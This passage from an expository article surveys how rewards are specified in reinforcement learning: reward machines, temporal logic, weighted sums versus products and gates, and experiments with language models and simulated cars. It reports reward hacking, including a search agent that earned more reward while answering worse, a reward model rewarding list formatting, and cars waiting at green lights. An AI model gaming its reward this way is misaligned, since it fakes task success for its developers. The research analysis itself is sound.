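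| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision yet | Car arrives | Finished | 1 |
| No collision yet | Car collides | Has collided | 0 |
| No collision yet | Anything else | No collision yet | 0 |
| Has collided | Anything | Has collided | 0 |

A learning algorithm can treat each pair of an ordinary state and a memory state as a single state. Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this works even when the environment's probabilities are unknown, because the algorithm can update the memory after each observed step.

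Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing the requirements themselves. It adds "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The requirement for a car trip is

(not collided) until arrived.

Here "until" also requires the car to arrive at some point, so a parked car fails, although it would satisfy "always not collided". A policy's score is the probability that its trip satisfies the formula. Camacho and colleagues translate formulas of this kind automatically, first into a machine that tracks whether the history satisfies the formula, and then into a reward machine. In the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they report that the translation tools work well in practice.

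### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, arriving safely after T steps is worth γᵀ instead of 1, so the agent no longer maximises the probability of success but trades safety for speed. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, arriving one second later multiplies the return by 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. An agent that could always arrive safely would therefore accept up to a 9.6% chance of crashing to save one second, and up to 63% to save ten.

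A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem, but no fixed value removes it in every environment. Alur and colleagues proved this for the simple goal of reaching some state. For any discounted reward, even one with memory, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return isn't the one most likely to reach the goal. In their proof, one route always reaches the goal but is so slow that discounting removes almost all of its value, so a faster route that sometimes fails gets a higher return.

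For tasks without an end, using the average reward per step avoids this. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal. The long-run average is then 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) extended this to every requirement that LTL can express, which Alur and colleagues had left as an open problem.

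A reward function needs memory to express some requirements. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never leaves its starting place and a car that fills up once, then returns and stays there forever, behave the same way in the long run, so any reward function without memory gives them the same average reward.

Such goals are harder to learn than to state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that if no fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a formula is true, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of practice. For example, if the goal is to stay in a good state forever, no number of trials can show whether the probability of staying there is exactly 1 or slightly less. Littman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each requirement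 a random deadline that is equally likely to expire at every step, which has much the same effect as discounting. A car trip with a time limit doesn't have the problem, and its undiscounted return already gives the right answer.

### What Markov rewards can express

Flags and reward machines are necessary because Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

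A reward function cannot express the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state records only the current position. Driving has a similar rule: keep left everywhere or keep right everywhere. Suppose the state shows only which stretch of road the car is on. If both policies are optimal, then left and right are both optimal on every stretch, so a policy that switches sides at random is optimal too. Adding the side the car last used to the state would solve this, because the reward could then penalise switching.

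Tasks with no matching reward function are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and computed whether each set had a matching reward function. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike.

A later theorem by Bowling and colleagues (2023), which Abel and Ho restate, shows that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. The goal of arriving without a collision satisfies this axiom, because an ordinary step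 leaves the difference unchanged (a factor of 1) and a collision makes everything after it irrelevant (a factor of 0), which has the same effect on the return as ending the trip.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. None was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Discounted reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each produce rankings that the other can't. An LTL formula is either true or false, so when the environment and policies are deterministic, every policy scores 1 or 0. In that case, LTL can't rank arriving safely above staying parked and also rank staying parked above crashing, as a driving objective must.

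### A crashed car and a parked car

All-or-nothing success gives a crashed car and a parked car the same score of zero. A policy with a 1% chance of arriving safely and a 99% chance of crashing therefore has an expected return of 0.01, which is higher than the return for staying parked. The indifference point is the probability of success at which a gamble is as good as a given safe outcome, which here is staying parked. It is zero under all-or-nothing success and 0.83 under the returns in Knox's slides, which are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing.

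This matters only if the car can decline to drive or stop somewhere safe. If every trip ends in either a safe arrival or a crash, and all crashes are equally bad, the policy most likely to succeed is also the least likely to crash, so a conjunction ranks policies the same way a collision penalty would. Real drivers do have a third option, and Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather because a collision is too likely.

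Pure conjunction also ignores how much harm a collision does. Suppose a car must either scrape a parked van or swerve, and swerving has a 5% chance of touching nothing and a 95% chance of hitting a cyclist. Swerving scores higher under the conjunction because it is the only option that can succeed. Once the car has hit something, every policy scores zero for the rest of the trip, so the car has no reason to avoid a second collision.

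An untrained agent also learns very little from the reward. If it has an even chance of getting through each of 20 junctions, it completes the route about once in a million trips, and every other trip earns the same reward of zero. Camacho and colleagues write that rewards this rare can require millions of practice runs. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in automated theorem proving, where randomly chosen logical rules rarely lead to a proof.

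The lack of signal is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the designer can keep the conjunction as the measure of success and add reward shaping during training. The shaping must take a particular form, or it can change which policy is best. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner whose intermediate goal is to beat yesterday's time. Unless the penalty for slowing down is as large as the reward for speeding up, the runner's best plan is to slow down and improve again and again. Camacho and colleagues derive shaping rewards automatically from the structure of a reward machine, and in their experiments the resulting methods solved problems that standard algorithms could not reasonably solve.

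### Grading the requirements

Shaping doesn't change what the designer values, so the other two problems remain. One reply is to grade each requirement, so that partial success earns partial credit. Grading is harder than it looks, even for progress towards the destination.

All-or-nothing success correctly ranks the two ride services from section 2, giving 0.5 to the one that cancels half its trips and 0 to the one that always stops halfway. Grading each trip by the share of the route covered would give both services an average of 0.5.

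Knox and colleagues still don't recommend a simple yes-or-no attribute for arriving, because places short of the destination can differ a lot in value to a passenger. They suspect that the worst place to be dropped off is usually far from both the start and the destination. The purpose of the trip also matters, since someone going to a drug store for urgent medicine loses more from an early stop than someone going for a snack. The car is unlikely to have this information, though passengers could choose to say that a trip is important.

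If their suspicion is right, the value of progress falls before it rises. For example, staying at home might be worth 0.3 to the passenger, being left halfway 0, and arriving 1. The service that cancels half its trips then averages 0.65, and the one that always stops halfway gets 0. A grade that increases with every metre would rank being left halfway above staying at home, and all-or-nothing success would rank them equal. A designer who wants a graded conjunction could multiply a drop-off score like this one by a safety score. A crash would still score zero, so the product alone can't rank a crash below the worst drop-off.

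### Adding a separate term for harm

Another reply is to keep the conjunction and subtract something for harm:

U = S − c·H

where S is 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise, H measures harm, and c is its weight. If H is 1 for any crash and 0 otherwise, a policy that always sets out and succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of p − c(1 − p). This is better than staying parked if p is above c/(1 + c). Even a c of 0.02 is enough to rule out the 1% gamble. A c of 5 puts the indifference point at 0.83, as in Knox's slides, and rescaling U to run from 0 to 1 then gives 0.83·u₂ + 0.17·u₁·u₂, where u₁ stands for arriving and u₂ for avoiding a collision. This is the function from section 2 under which arriving is worth nothing after a crash.

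H can also vary with severity, from a small value for a scraped bumper to a very large one for an injury. The car in the earlier example would then scrape the van rather than risk hitting the cyclist, and it would have a reason to avoid a second collision.

*A Unified Approach to Multi-task Legged Navigation* (2024) similarly separates requirements from rewards for a simulated hopping robot. To succeed, the robot must avoid serious hazards until it reaches a goal, which the paper writes as an LTL formula without any rewards. Optional tasks earn separate rewards of 20 and 5, and crossing a weak hazard subtracts 0.5 from the score but doesn't make the robot fail.

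The harm term means that somebody has to choose a weight again, and it may have to be very large. For the car to stay parked unless it has a 99.99% chance of arriving safely, c must be 9,999. A penalty that large can teach an untrained agent never to move, because its early driving is too dangerous to be worth the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

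## Policies that no choice of weights selects

A designer who dislikes what an agent has learned will often change the weights and train it again. This can never produce some policies, because under every set of weights some other policy scores higher. Three invented driving policies show how this happens. Each gets a score from 0 to 1 for progress and another for safety (for example, how much room it leaves around other road users). For simplicity, these scores are the same on every trip.

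| Policy | Progress | Safety | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Parked | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |

Suppose a fast policy scores 1 on progress and 0 on safety, a parked policy scores 0 on progress and 1 on safety, and a middle policy scores 0.4 on both. Let w be the weight on progress and 1 − w the weight on safety. The weights can be made to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects the ranking. The weighted sum is then w for the fast policy, 1 − w for the parked policy, and 0.4 for the middle policy. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the middle policy. Ranking by the minimum of the two scores does select it, by 0.4 to 0, and so does ranking by their product, by 0.16 to 0.

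### The Pareto front and the convex hull

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies above are on the front, since switching from any one of them to another lowers the score on at least one attribute. A fourth policy scoring (0.3, 0.3) would not be on the front, because the middle policy dominates it.

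The convex hull is a smaller set, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines as the policies that are best for at least one set of weights. (In geometry the term has a slightly different meaning.) On a graph with progress on one axis and safety on the other, policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. As this line slides outwards, the last policy it touches is the best one for those weights. That policy can be at a point that sticks out, but never in a dent.

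The algebra is short. Suppose that choosing policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise gives better averages than policy M on every attribute. Write w·M for the weighted sum of M's scores. Then for any positive weights

w·M < p(w·A) + (1 − p)(w·B) ≤ max(w·A, w·B),

so A or B beats M. The middle policy is in this position because the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5).

Roijers and colleagues give an example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if that site has less to mine, there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most.

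Whether a policy sits in a dent depends on how the designer measures the attributes. Taking the square root of each score raises the middle policy's scores from 0.4 to 0.63 and leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged. With equal weights, the middle policy then totals 0.63 and beats the others, which total 0.5. So a designer who wants the middle policy can use a sum of curved attributes, which section 2 showed to be a legitimate additive utility function, instead of a conjunction.

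### Tossing a coin between the extremes

A well-known reply to the example is that the car could toss a coin before each trip to choose between the fast policy and the parked one. Its average scores would then be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle policy on both attributes. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy and show that, for any policy in a dent, some mixture of policies on the hull has averages at least as good on every attribute. They conclude that a designer needs the full Pareto front only if the utility function may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic.

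But a weighted sum doesn't select the coin toss either. The coin toss scores 0.5 at every weight, so one of the extremes scores higher unless w is exactly 0.5, where the fast policy, the parked policy and every mixture of them tie. A designer who wants the mixture has to find the two extremes first and then combine them some other way.

The coin toss also never produces a trip that resembles its averages. Half the trips are fast and unsafe, and on the other half the car doesn't move. Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a policy could give one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither relief nor side effects. The averages might look excellent, but each patient would probably be unhappy. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add the case of a reservoir,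 where nobody should accept a policy that might open the gates and flood the town below, however good its other outcomes.

### Utility of averages or average of utilities

Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on a choice that came up in section 3: whether to combine the attributes before or after averaging over trips. Let X stand for the list of attribute totals from one trip. The designer can maximise either of two quantities:

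U(E[X]), the utility of the average totals

E[U(X)], the average of the utilities of single trips.

The "scalarised expected returns" criterion applies U to a policy's average returns, while "expected scalarised returns" applies U to the returns from each run and then averages the results. If U is the minimum, the coin toss has a utility of 0.5 under the first criterion and 0 under the second, while the middle policy has 0.4 under both. The criteria agree for a linear U because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

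Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the utility of the averages is the right measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, early days don't make up for late ones, and the average of the utilities is right. Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the averages when the same person uses the policy many times and the results accumulate, as they do in a taxi company's fuel bill. Collisions mostly don't accumulate in this way, since the trips on which a car stayed parked don't make up for hitting a cyclist on another. Yet Hayes and colleagues report that research on reinforcement learning with several objectives mostly uses the utility of the averages.

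*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, the default in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is to apply the utility function to the rewards at each step and add up the results. To see how all three differ, suppose an agent acts twice, each time choosing among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the utility function is the minimum.

| Behaviour | Totals | Utility of average totals | Average utility of totals | Utility at each step, added up |
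|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once, then take (3, 0) twice or (0, 3) twice | (6, 0) or (0, 6) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Take (3, 0), then (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Take (1, 1) twice | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Alternating gives the same averages as the coin toss, and does so on every run. Roijers and colleagues use the same three rewards, in an example adapted from White (1982), to show that an agent that acts forever does better on both attributes by alternating than by always taking (1, 1), if the discount factor is above 0.5. Alternating is a better reply to the three-policy example than the coin toss, but it only works for attributes where a shortfall can be made up later in the run. A shortfall in minerals can be made up, but driving carefully after a crash doesn't undo the crash.

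A non-linear utility function also makes the best action depend on the rewards already received. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5), and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. If the totals so far are (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with a utility of 7. If they are (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with 5 instead of 4. Standard learning algorithms ignore past rewards because those rewards add the same constant to the value of every option. With a non-linear utility function they don't, so the state has to include the totals so far, as in section 3.

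### Small changes of weight, large changes of behaviour

With the three driving policies, the car stays parked as w rises from 0 to 0.49, but at 0.51 it switches to the fast policy. A collision penalty can cause the same kind of sudden change. If the penalty for a crash is c instead of 50, the policy from section 1 that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 9 − 0.1c. If the only alternative is to stay parked, for a return of 0, the car sets out on every trip when c is 89 and on none when c is 91.

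A compromise on the hull can still be easy to miss. If the middle policy scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If it scored (0.51, 0.51), it would win only between 0.49 and 0.51, and a designer who tried 0.4 and then 0.6 would find only the two extreme policies.

Even when the available policies form a continuous range, the best policy doesn't always change smoothly with the weights. Let v be the car's speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and let progress equal v, with weight w on progress and 1 − w on safety. If safety is 1 − v², the best speed is w / (2(1 − w)), capped at 1, which rises smoothly from a third at w = 0.4 to a half at w = 0.5. If safety is instead (1 − v)², which falls fastest at low speeds, every speed is on the Pareto front, but the weighted sum is highest only at full speed or at zero. A designer who doesn't already know the shape of the front can't tell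 which case applies.

For these reasons, a weight is a poor guide to behaviour. Hayes and colleagues note that a designer who wants to double a power plant's average output can't simply double the weight on output. They also describe two studies of an industrial clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better. Different weights might have found those policies too, but the comparison shows that better policies can remain undiscovered after an acceptable first result.

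### Is one number enough?

These examples are part of a wider dispute. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also regard methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton said more bluntly after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

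Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate reward for each objective. They argue that vector methods are more general, because a single reward is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, whereas collapsing a vector into a scalar loses information. That is true of the algorithms, but Roijers and colleagues, who also favour explicit objectives, assume that somebody collapses the vector into a single utility, perhaps without writing it down, before choosing a policy. Both sides therefore end up with one number, but they disagree about whether the agent should learn from that number alone.

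Vamplew and colleagues also object that no linear weighting selects policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front. This objection applies only to linear combinations. The minimum and the product also return a single number, and both select the middle policy. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, makes the general point that if a function S combines a vector of values V, the agent is doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). Silver and colleagues don't restrict themselves to linear combinations either, since they include attitudes to risk.

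Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved the theorem from section 3 about which preferences a Markov reward can represent. One of its conditions is the independence axiom: if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. A designer who maximises the minimum of the averages violates this axiom. The designer prefers the middle policy to the fast one, because its minimum is 0.4 rather than 0. Mixing each of them half and half with the parked policy gives averages of (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), so the designer now prefers the mixture with the fast policy, whose minimum is 0.5 rather than 0.2. No Markov reward can express the minimum of the averages (section 3), and this example shows that no other way of scoring single trips can either.

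A designer who averages the utilities of individual trips satisfies the axiom, so one number per trip is enough. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn this number into a reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step causes. The reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which is why memory flags were needed in section 3.

Strict priorities are a better counterexample than dents to the idea that a single number can represent any preference. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent some of them. Suppose any reduction in the risk of a crash outweighs any amount of progress. Then staying parked is better than a gamble between arriving and crashing if the probability of arriving is below 1, and worse if it is exactly 1. Continuity, another of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, requires a probability at which the two options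 are equally good, and here there is none.

Part of the dispute concerns safety. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Their worry is reasonable, but it applies to a reward based only on pebbles. A scalar reward can include a penalty for harm, and using a vector doesn't guarantee that one is included. Their stronger argument is that designers will find it easier to specify several objectives separately than to combine them into one scalar.

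Keeping the attributes separate has practical advantages even when preferences are weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a car trained on a reward that balances travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and train the car again. An agent that has already learned policies for many weights can switch to a suitable one immediately.

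Separate values also help explain an agent's actions. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot learned only a single value, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, whereas separate values let it report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

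## Sums, products and gates compared in trained systems

A score can rank policies correctly and still be hard to learn from, so choosing between a sum and a conjunction depends partly on experiments. Researchers have trained both language models and simulated cars with each type of reward. Language models fit the same framework as cars. The policy gives the probability of each next word, a trajectory is a complete response to a prompt, and the attributes are qualities of the response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

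### The log-sigmoid rule

The reward for a language model often comes from a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each response a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Developers with a separate reward model for each quality most often combine the scores in a weighted sum.

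Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a conjunctive rule instead. Let π₀ be the policy before this stage of training. Their ideal policy writes what π₀ would write, but only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, its probability of writing response y is proportional to

π₀(y) × P(y is good).

Training maximises the average utility minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

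E[u(y)] − β·KL(π, π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. By a standard result, the policy that maximises this quantity has probabilities proportional to π₀(y)·exp(u(y)/β). With β = 1, it equals the ideal policy if

u(y) = log P(y is good).

Other values of β make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

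The next step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, so P(y is good) = σ(r(y) − r_ref). With several qualities, the response has to be good on all of them. If the judgement on each quality is independent of the others once the prompt and the response are fixed, the probability of being good on all of them is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

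u(y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ,ref).

Their example compares two responses.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good on the first quality | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Chance of being good on the second quality | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The raw scores tie because Response B's very high score on the second quality makes up for its weak score on the first. If β is 1 and both responses were equally likely before training, training under the new rule makes Response A about 1.8 times as likely as Response B.

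The rule also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising a response's chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under the new rule.

This utility has a separate term for each quality, like the sum of logarithms in section 3, so its average is the same for Policy 1 and Policy 2. This matters little for a language model, which controls its own words and can learn to write responses that are good on every quality. But a car doesn't control the traffic it meets, so if a designer applied the same rule to the outcomes of trips, the reward would no longer require each trip to be good on every quality.

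### Helpful and harmless responses

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, all from Anthropic. As a baseline, they tried nine weightings of the raw scores and reported the best. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both qualities.

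The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the weighted sum, however far training had moved the model from its starting point. It also produced more balanced responses, whereas the weighted sum tended to produce responses with one high score and one much lower score.

Some of this gain doesn't come from conjunction, because the log-sigmoid reward also did better than the raw score when the model trained on a single quality. It reduced two tricks that raise the raw score without improving the response: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

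Wang and colleagues separated the two effects with a test that required no further training. They drew up to 191 responses to each prompt from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Reducing the reward for very high scores on one quality can't change which response ranks first on that quality, so any difference in this test must come from how the rule combines the two scores. The log-sigmoid sum also did best in this test, which is the paper's best evidence that the conjunction itself helps.

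The rule has no weights, but the choice of reference responses has a similar effect. A lower reference for one quality makes that quality easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. Wang and colleagues set the references partly by looking at which weights had worked best for the baseline. The references also have to suit each prompt. When the researchers used the same reference value for every prompt, the log-sigmoid reward did worse than the raw score.

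The independence assumption may not hold. Suppose half of all raters think a frank answer about medication is both helpful and harmless, and the other half think it is neither. The chance that a rater judges the answer favourably is 0.5 for each quality and also 0.5 for both together, but the rule gives 0.25 for both. In general, if the separate chances are p and q, the chance of both can be anywhere from p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q.

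The assumption hardly matters for the two responses in the table. Response A's chance of being good on both qualities must be between 0.8 and 0.9, and Response B's between 0.44 and 0.45, so A is at least 1.78 times as likely to be good on both. The error can be much larger when the chances are close to 0.5, or when several reward models measure nearly the same thing and the rule counts one fault several times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores don't show how the judgements interact, so any rule that uses only these scores needs an assumption about this.

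### Multiplying simple features of a text

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) compared a product and a sum of the same features. For open-ended questions, they multiplied the response's length in hundreds of words, the share of its three-word sequences that were unique, and its relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer.

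| | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against an older model | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 165 | 199 |
| Repetition of four-word sequences | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Overlap with expected answers on 119 other tasks (ROUGE) | 34.9 | 31.4 |

The win rates are effectively equal, since a gap of one percentage point is about eight of the 805 prompts. The clearer differences are in length, repetition and performance on the other tasks. In a sum, another hundred words add the same reward however irrelevant or repetitive the response is, whereas in a product they add less when relevance is low or repetition is high.

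### A search agent that earned more by answering worse

The most detailed recent account of a failed sum is Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about one author's training runs on one or a few graphics processors. Verma trained a language model with four billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was

R = F₁ + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions.

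F₁ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the pages the agent found. The other three terms penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

After 500 training steps, the agent gave the exact answer to an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. After 1,000 steps its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but it gave the exact answer to only 19.9%. It had learned to collect the points for grounding and efficient searching, which don't require a correct answer. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, degenerate output. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

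Verma's solution was a gate, a factor that switches the other terms on only as the answer becomes correct:

R = F₁ + F₁·σ(F₁)·A,

where A stands for the grounding reward minus the three penalties. The gate F₁·σ(F₁) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F₁ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the agent then stopped sacrificing correctness for the other terms.

Verma prefers this gradual gate to one that jumps from 0 to 1, partly because it gives some credit to answers that are nearly right. Verma also cites the fact that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this can't be an advantage here, since the algorithms in question never differentiate the reward function.

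The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty searches gets the same reward, zero, as a wrong answer after one. If the penalties on a perfect answer exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.4, the total is negative, and the agent would earn more by answering wrongly. The penalty weights therefore still matter. In a later chapter on agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends penalising unsafe, repeated and badly formed actions whether or not the task succeeds, and gating only extras such as efficiency.

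Gating also has the limit that section 3 described for rewards that are rarely above zero. If the agent almost never gets an answer right, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the other terms. Verma suggests giving the agent examples to imitate first, or starting with easier questions.

Small enough weights would have limited the damage from the linear reward, so Verma's further claim that no choice of weights could have fixed it is too strong. Verma reasons that some combination of the other terms would always earn reward without a correct answer. But if the other four terms can change the total by at most 0.05, the policy with the highest average reward has an average F₁ within 0.05 of the best possible. Weights this small might have little influence on how the agent searches.

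Verma also tried rewarding correctness alone. Training collapsed, the agent made many pointless searches, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Training with an ungated sum did not collapse, but its results declined, so the sum was worse than the gated reward but better than rewarding correctness alone.

These scores are uncertain. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the discrepancy. It is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that revealed the problem with the linear reward. Verma calculates that showing a five-point gain takes about 16 runs of each version. The collapses are harder to explain as measurement error, but a different setup might not reproduce them.

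### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist that a grader, often another language model, uses to mark a response. It raises the same question with more requirements. Suppose a medical answer must meet ten requirements, including a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. An answer that omits only the warning gets 9 out of 10 under a plain sum and 0 under an all-or-nothing score.

Suppose also that the grader marks each item correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A flawless answer then passes all ten items about 60% of the time, and an answer with one fault about 3% of the time, so the all-or-nothing score separates the two well. But answers with five or six faults almost never pass, so the score gives a weak model nothing to learn from. A sum still scores an answer with five faults 0.9 points higher, on average, than an answer with six.

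A gate combines these advantages by multiplying the sum of the ordinary items by a score for the essential ones. Somebody has to decide which items are essential, and that choice may matter more than the exact weights on the rest. The log-sigmoid rule could also work if the grader gave probabilities, but rubric items often overlap, which makes it harder to justify treating them as independent.

### Sums and products in simulated driving

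Jaeger and colleagues trained cars in the CARLA simulator on two rewards. The first came from Roach, a popular earlier system, and adds terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. The second, for their own system CaRL, is

r = (progress × p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

Progress is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 when the car meets a requirement and lower when it doesn't. The factor for speeding falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit, and driving on the sidewalk gives a factor of 0. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and subtracts T = 1. Other serious faults, such as leaving the road, end the trip but don't subtract T.

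The table gives the average driving score out of 100, with the variation between training runs. The mini-batch size is the number of simulated steps the algorithm uses for each update.

| Mini-batch size | Roach's sum | CaRL's product |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 ± 7 | 21 ± 11 |
| 1,024 | 2 ± 2 | 38 ± 3 |

The sum scored higher with the smaller mini-batch size, and the product scored higher with the larger one. At their best settings they were close, with 34 for the sum and 38 for the product. But larger mini-batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. With a mini-batch size of 16,384 and 300 million simulated steps instead of 10 million, CaRL scored 64.

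Jaeger and colleagues attribute the sum's failure to a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse. On many routes the car didn't drive, because a stationary car still gets the rewards for position and orientation. In other runs the car learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because Roach's reward function rewards the car at every step for having the right speed, and the right speed at a red light is zero. Under CaRL's product, a stationary car gets no reward, even if its position and orientation are good.

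The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the terms, because Roach's reward also relies on hand-written rules for the desired speed and position. A car can collect reward by waiting if it is rewarded at every step for being in a good state, but a sum doesn't have to work this way. In the original CARLA reward in section 1, every term measures a change since the previous step, so a stationary car gets no reward.

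Multiplication alone doesn't rank crashes correctly. Without discounting, a car that drives perfectly and then crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 under CaRL's reward, while a parked car earns 0. CaRL therefore fails a test that seven of the nine earlier rewards checked by Knox and colleagues also failed. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that an untrained car doesn't learn to avoid driving.

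No formula can enforce a requirement that the designer leaves out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by having them drive among copies of themselves. They attribute part of the gap between their cars and an earlier system to reward hacking at traffic lights and the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Benchmarks that multiply penalties

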